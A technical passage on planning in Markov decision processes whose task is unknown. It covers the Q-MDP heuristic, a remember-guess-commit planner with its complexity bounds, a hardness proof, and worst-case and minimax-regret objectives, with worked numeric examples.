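### Planning as if the task were about to be revealed

Kwon and colleagues used a heuristic called Q-MDP in their experiments. It solves each task as an ordinary MDP to find Q_m(s,a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then playing optimally in task m. It then chooses the action with the largest average over tasks, Σ_m b(m)Q_m(s,a), where b(m) is the current probability that the task is m. This takes little more computation than solving M ordinary MDPs.

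Q-MDP computes its average as if the player will know the task from the next step on, so an action scores no higher for helping to identify the task. In the two-action example from the first section, opening with a or with b gets the same score of 0.50 + 0.85 = 1.35, although a leads to 1.28 and b to 1.21.

The loss can be much larger if there is a third action c that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.51 in both tasks. Q-MDP then chooses c, which has the highest score, 1.36. Since c reveals nothing about the task, the belief never changes, and Q-MDP chooses c at every step. Its average total reward over a 100-step episode is 51. A player who starts with a, keeps playing it if it gives a reward, and otherwise switches permanently to b averages about 78.

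### Remember, guess, commit

Chen and colleagues' 2024 planner is for tasks that the player can tell apart. It uses the full history for the first W steps, then guesses the task and follows the best policy for that task, with no further use of memory. Chen and colleagues compute the plan as follows:

1. Solve each task as an ordinary MDP from step W onwards.
2. For every possible history up to step W, find the most likely task. Give the history a value equal to the belief in that task times the task's optimal remaining reward.
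3. Work backwards from these values through all shorter histories, choosing the best action at each.

The loss comes only from wrong guesses. Suppose the player guesses task m after W steps, with belief b(m), and let V_m be the optimal remaining reward in that task. Since the total reward is at most 1, no policy can earn more than b(m)V_m + 1 − b(m) from that point. The planner's policy earns at least b(m)V_m, so it falls short by at most 1 − b(m), the probability that the guess is wrong. Working backwards through the first W steps extends this bound to the whole episode, so the planner's policy loses at most the probability that the best policy would leave the task misidentified at step W.

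If the tasks are δ-strongly separated, with δ now a total variation distance, that probability falls below ε after about 2 log(M/ε)/δ² steps. The planner then takes time

(SA)^(2δ⁻² log(M/ε))

times a polynomial in M, S, A and H. Separation at every state-action pair is more than it needs. Because the planner already knows the tasks and doesn't have to explore, it is enough for the tasks to differ sufficiently under one optimal policy.

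For δ = 0.2, M = 10 and ε = 0.01, the exponent is 50 × ln 1,000, or about 345. With 15 states and three actions, 45³⁴⁵ is about 10⁵⁷⁰. The belief grid needs far less computation in this case. Even for episodes of 1,000 steps, it has about 10⁵⁰ points for the same accuracy, if the constant in its exponent is 1. The short-memory planner has the better bound only when there are many tasks, because its exponent grows with log M instead of M. With these values of δ, ε, S, A and H, the two bounds cross at about 160 tasks, where neither computation is remotely feasible.

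### Why separation does not make planning easy

Chen and colleagues also prove that approximating the best value is NP-hard for separated tasks. They start from the 3SAT construction and add a random symbol to every state. Each clause now has two tasks, whose symbol probabilities are biased slightly in opposite directions. These biases separate every pair of tasks by δ at every step.

With n variables, δ is 1/√n and each episode has n + 1 steps, which is too short for the symbols to identify the clause. For any sequence of symbols, the probability averaged over a clause's two tasks is at least about e⁻⁸, or 1/3,000, of its value without the leanings. The player therefore can't safely ignore any clause. If the puzzle has no solution, even the best policy loses at least about 1/(3,000N), a gap that a sufficiently accurate planner would reveal.

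A more precise lower bound assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that solving 3SAT with n variables takes time exponential in n. Choosing one of A actions can set log₂A variables at once, so an episode of about log(1/ε)/δ² steps can encode a 3SAT instance with n of order log A · log(1/ε)/δ². Time exponential in n is then A raised to a power of order log(1/ε)/δ². When ε is small enough compared with δ, no planner can have an exponent that grows more slowly than this. For larger ε, a second construction gives an exponent of order log M/(δ² log log M). The two bounds nearly match the short-memory planner's exponent, although its base is SA instead of A.

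Longer episodes can make separated tasks learnable, but they don't reduce the computation needed for planning in the worst case. The reward may depend on choices the player has to make before it can recognise the task, and extra steps afterwards don't make those choices easier to compute.

### Planning for the worst task

All these planners maximise the average over tasks. A hospital might instead want a policy that works acceptably for every type of patient, including rare ones. *An Introduction to Multi-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin, 2026) surveys research on both goals. Most of that research is about tasks that run indefinitely and have an aim such as reaching a target state.

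In the two-action example, the policy with the best average earns 1.73 in task 1 but only 0.83 in task 2. Opening with b and switching after no reward earns 0.96 in task 1 and 1.46 in task 2, and no deterministic policy has a better worst case. The player can improve the worst case by choosing between these two policies at random before the episode. Picking the second with probability 9/14 earns 1.235 on average in each task. Randomising never helps with the average objective, because at least one policy in the mixture must do as well as the mixture.

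*Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) proves that the best worst-case value equals the best average value under the least favourable task weights. In the example, those weights are 0.45 and 0.55, and the best average under them is again 1.235. Running a planner for the average objective over a grid of weights can therefore approximate the worst-case value.

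The planner for the average objective rounds beliefs and drops tasks that have become very unlikely. Observations that distinguish the remaining tasks will, with high probability, eventually make one of them unlikely enough to drop. The planner can therefore approximate the value to any chosen accuracy even when play never ends, which no algorithm can do for general POMDPs. It needs polynomial memory if the input probabilities are written in a form whose length grows with their denominators, and exponential memory otherwise. The best earlier method for the worst-case value needed doubly exponential memory. The exact value problem remains open for both objectives.

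Another goal is to limit how far the player falls short of someone who is told the task. Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017), in *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*, minimise the largest such shortfall over all tasks. They call this shortfall regret, but it measures the reward lost by not knowing which of the known tasks is running, not the reward lost while learning the tasks themselves. In the example, a fair coin flip between the same two policies earns 1.345 in task 1 and 1.145 in task 2. Both are 0.455 below what a player who knew the task would earn, and no policy has a smaller maximum shortfall.

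Zhang and colleagues limit the computation by updating the policy's belief about the task for only the first L steps. After that, the policy uses the current state and the belief from step L. They prove that a policy with any positive L does at least as well as one with no memory.
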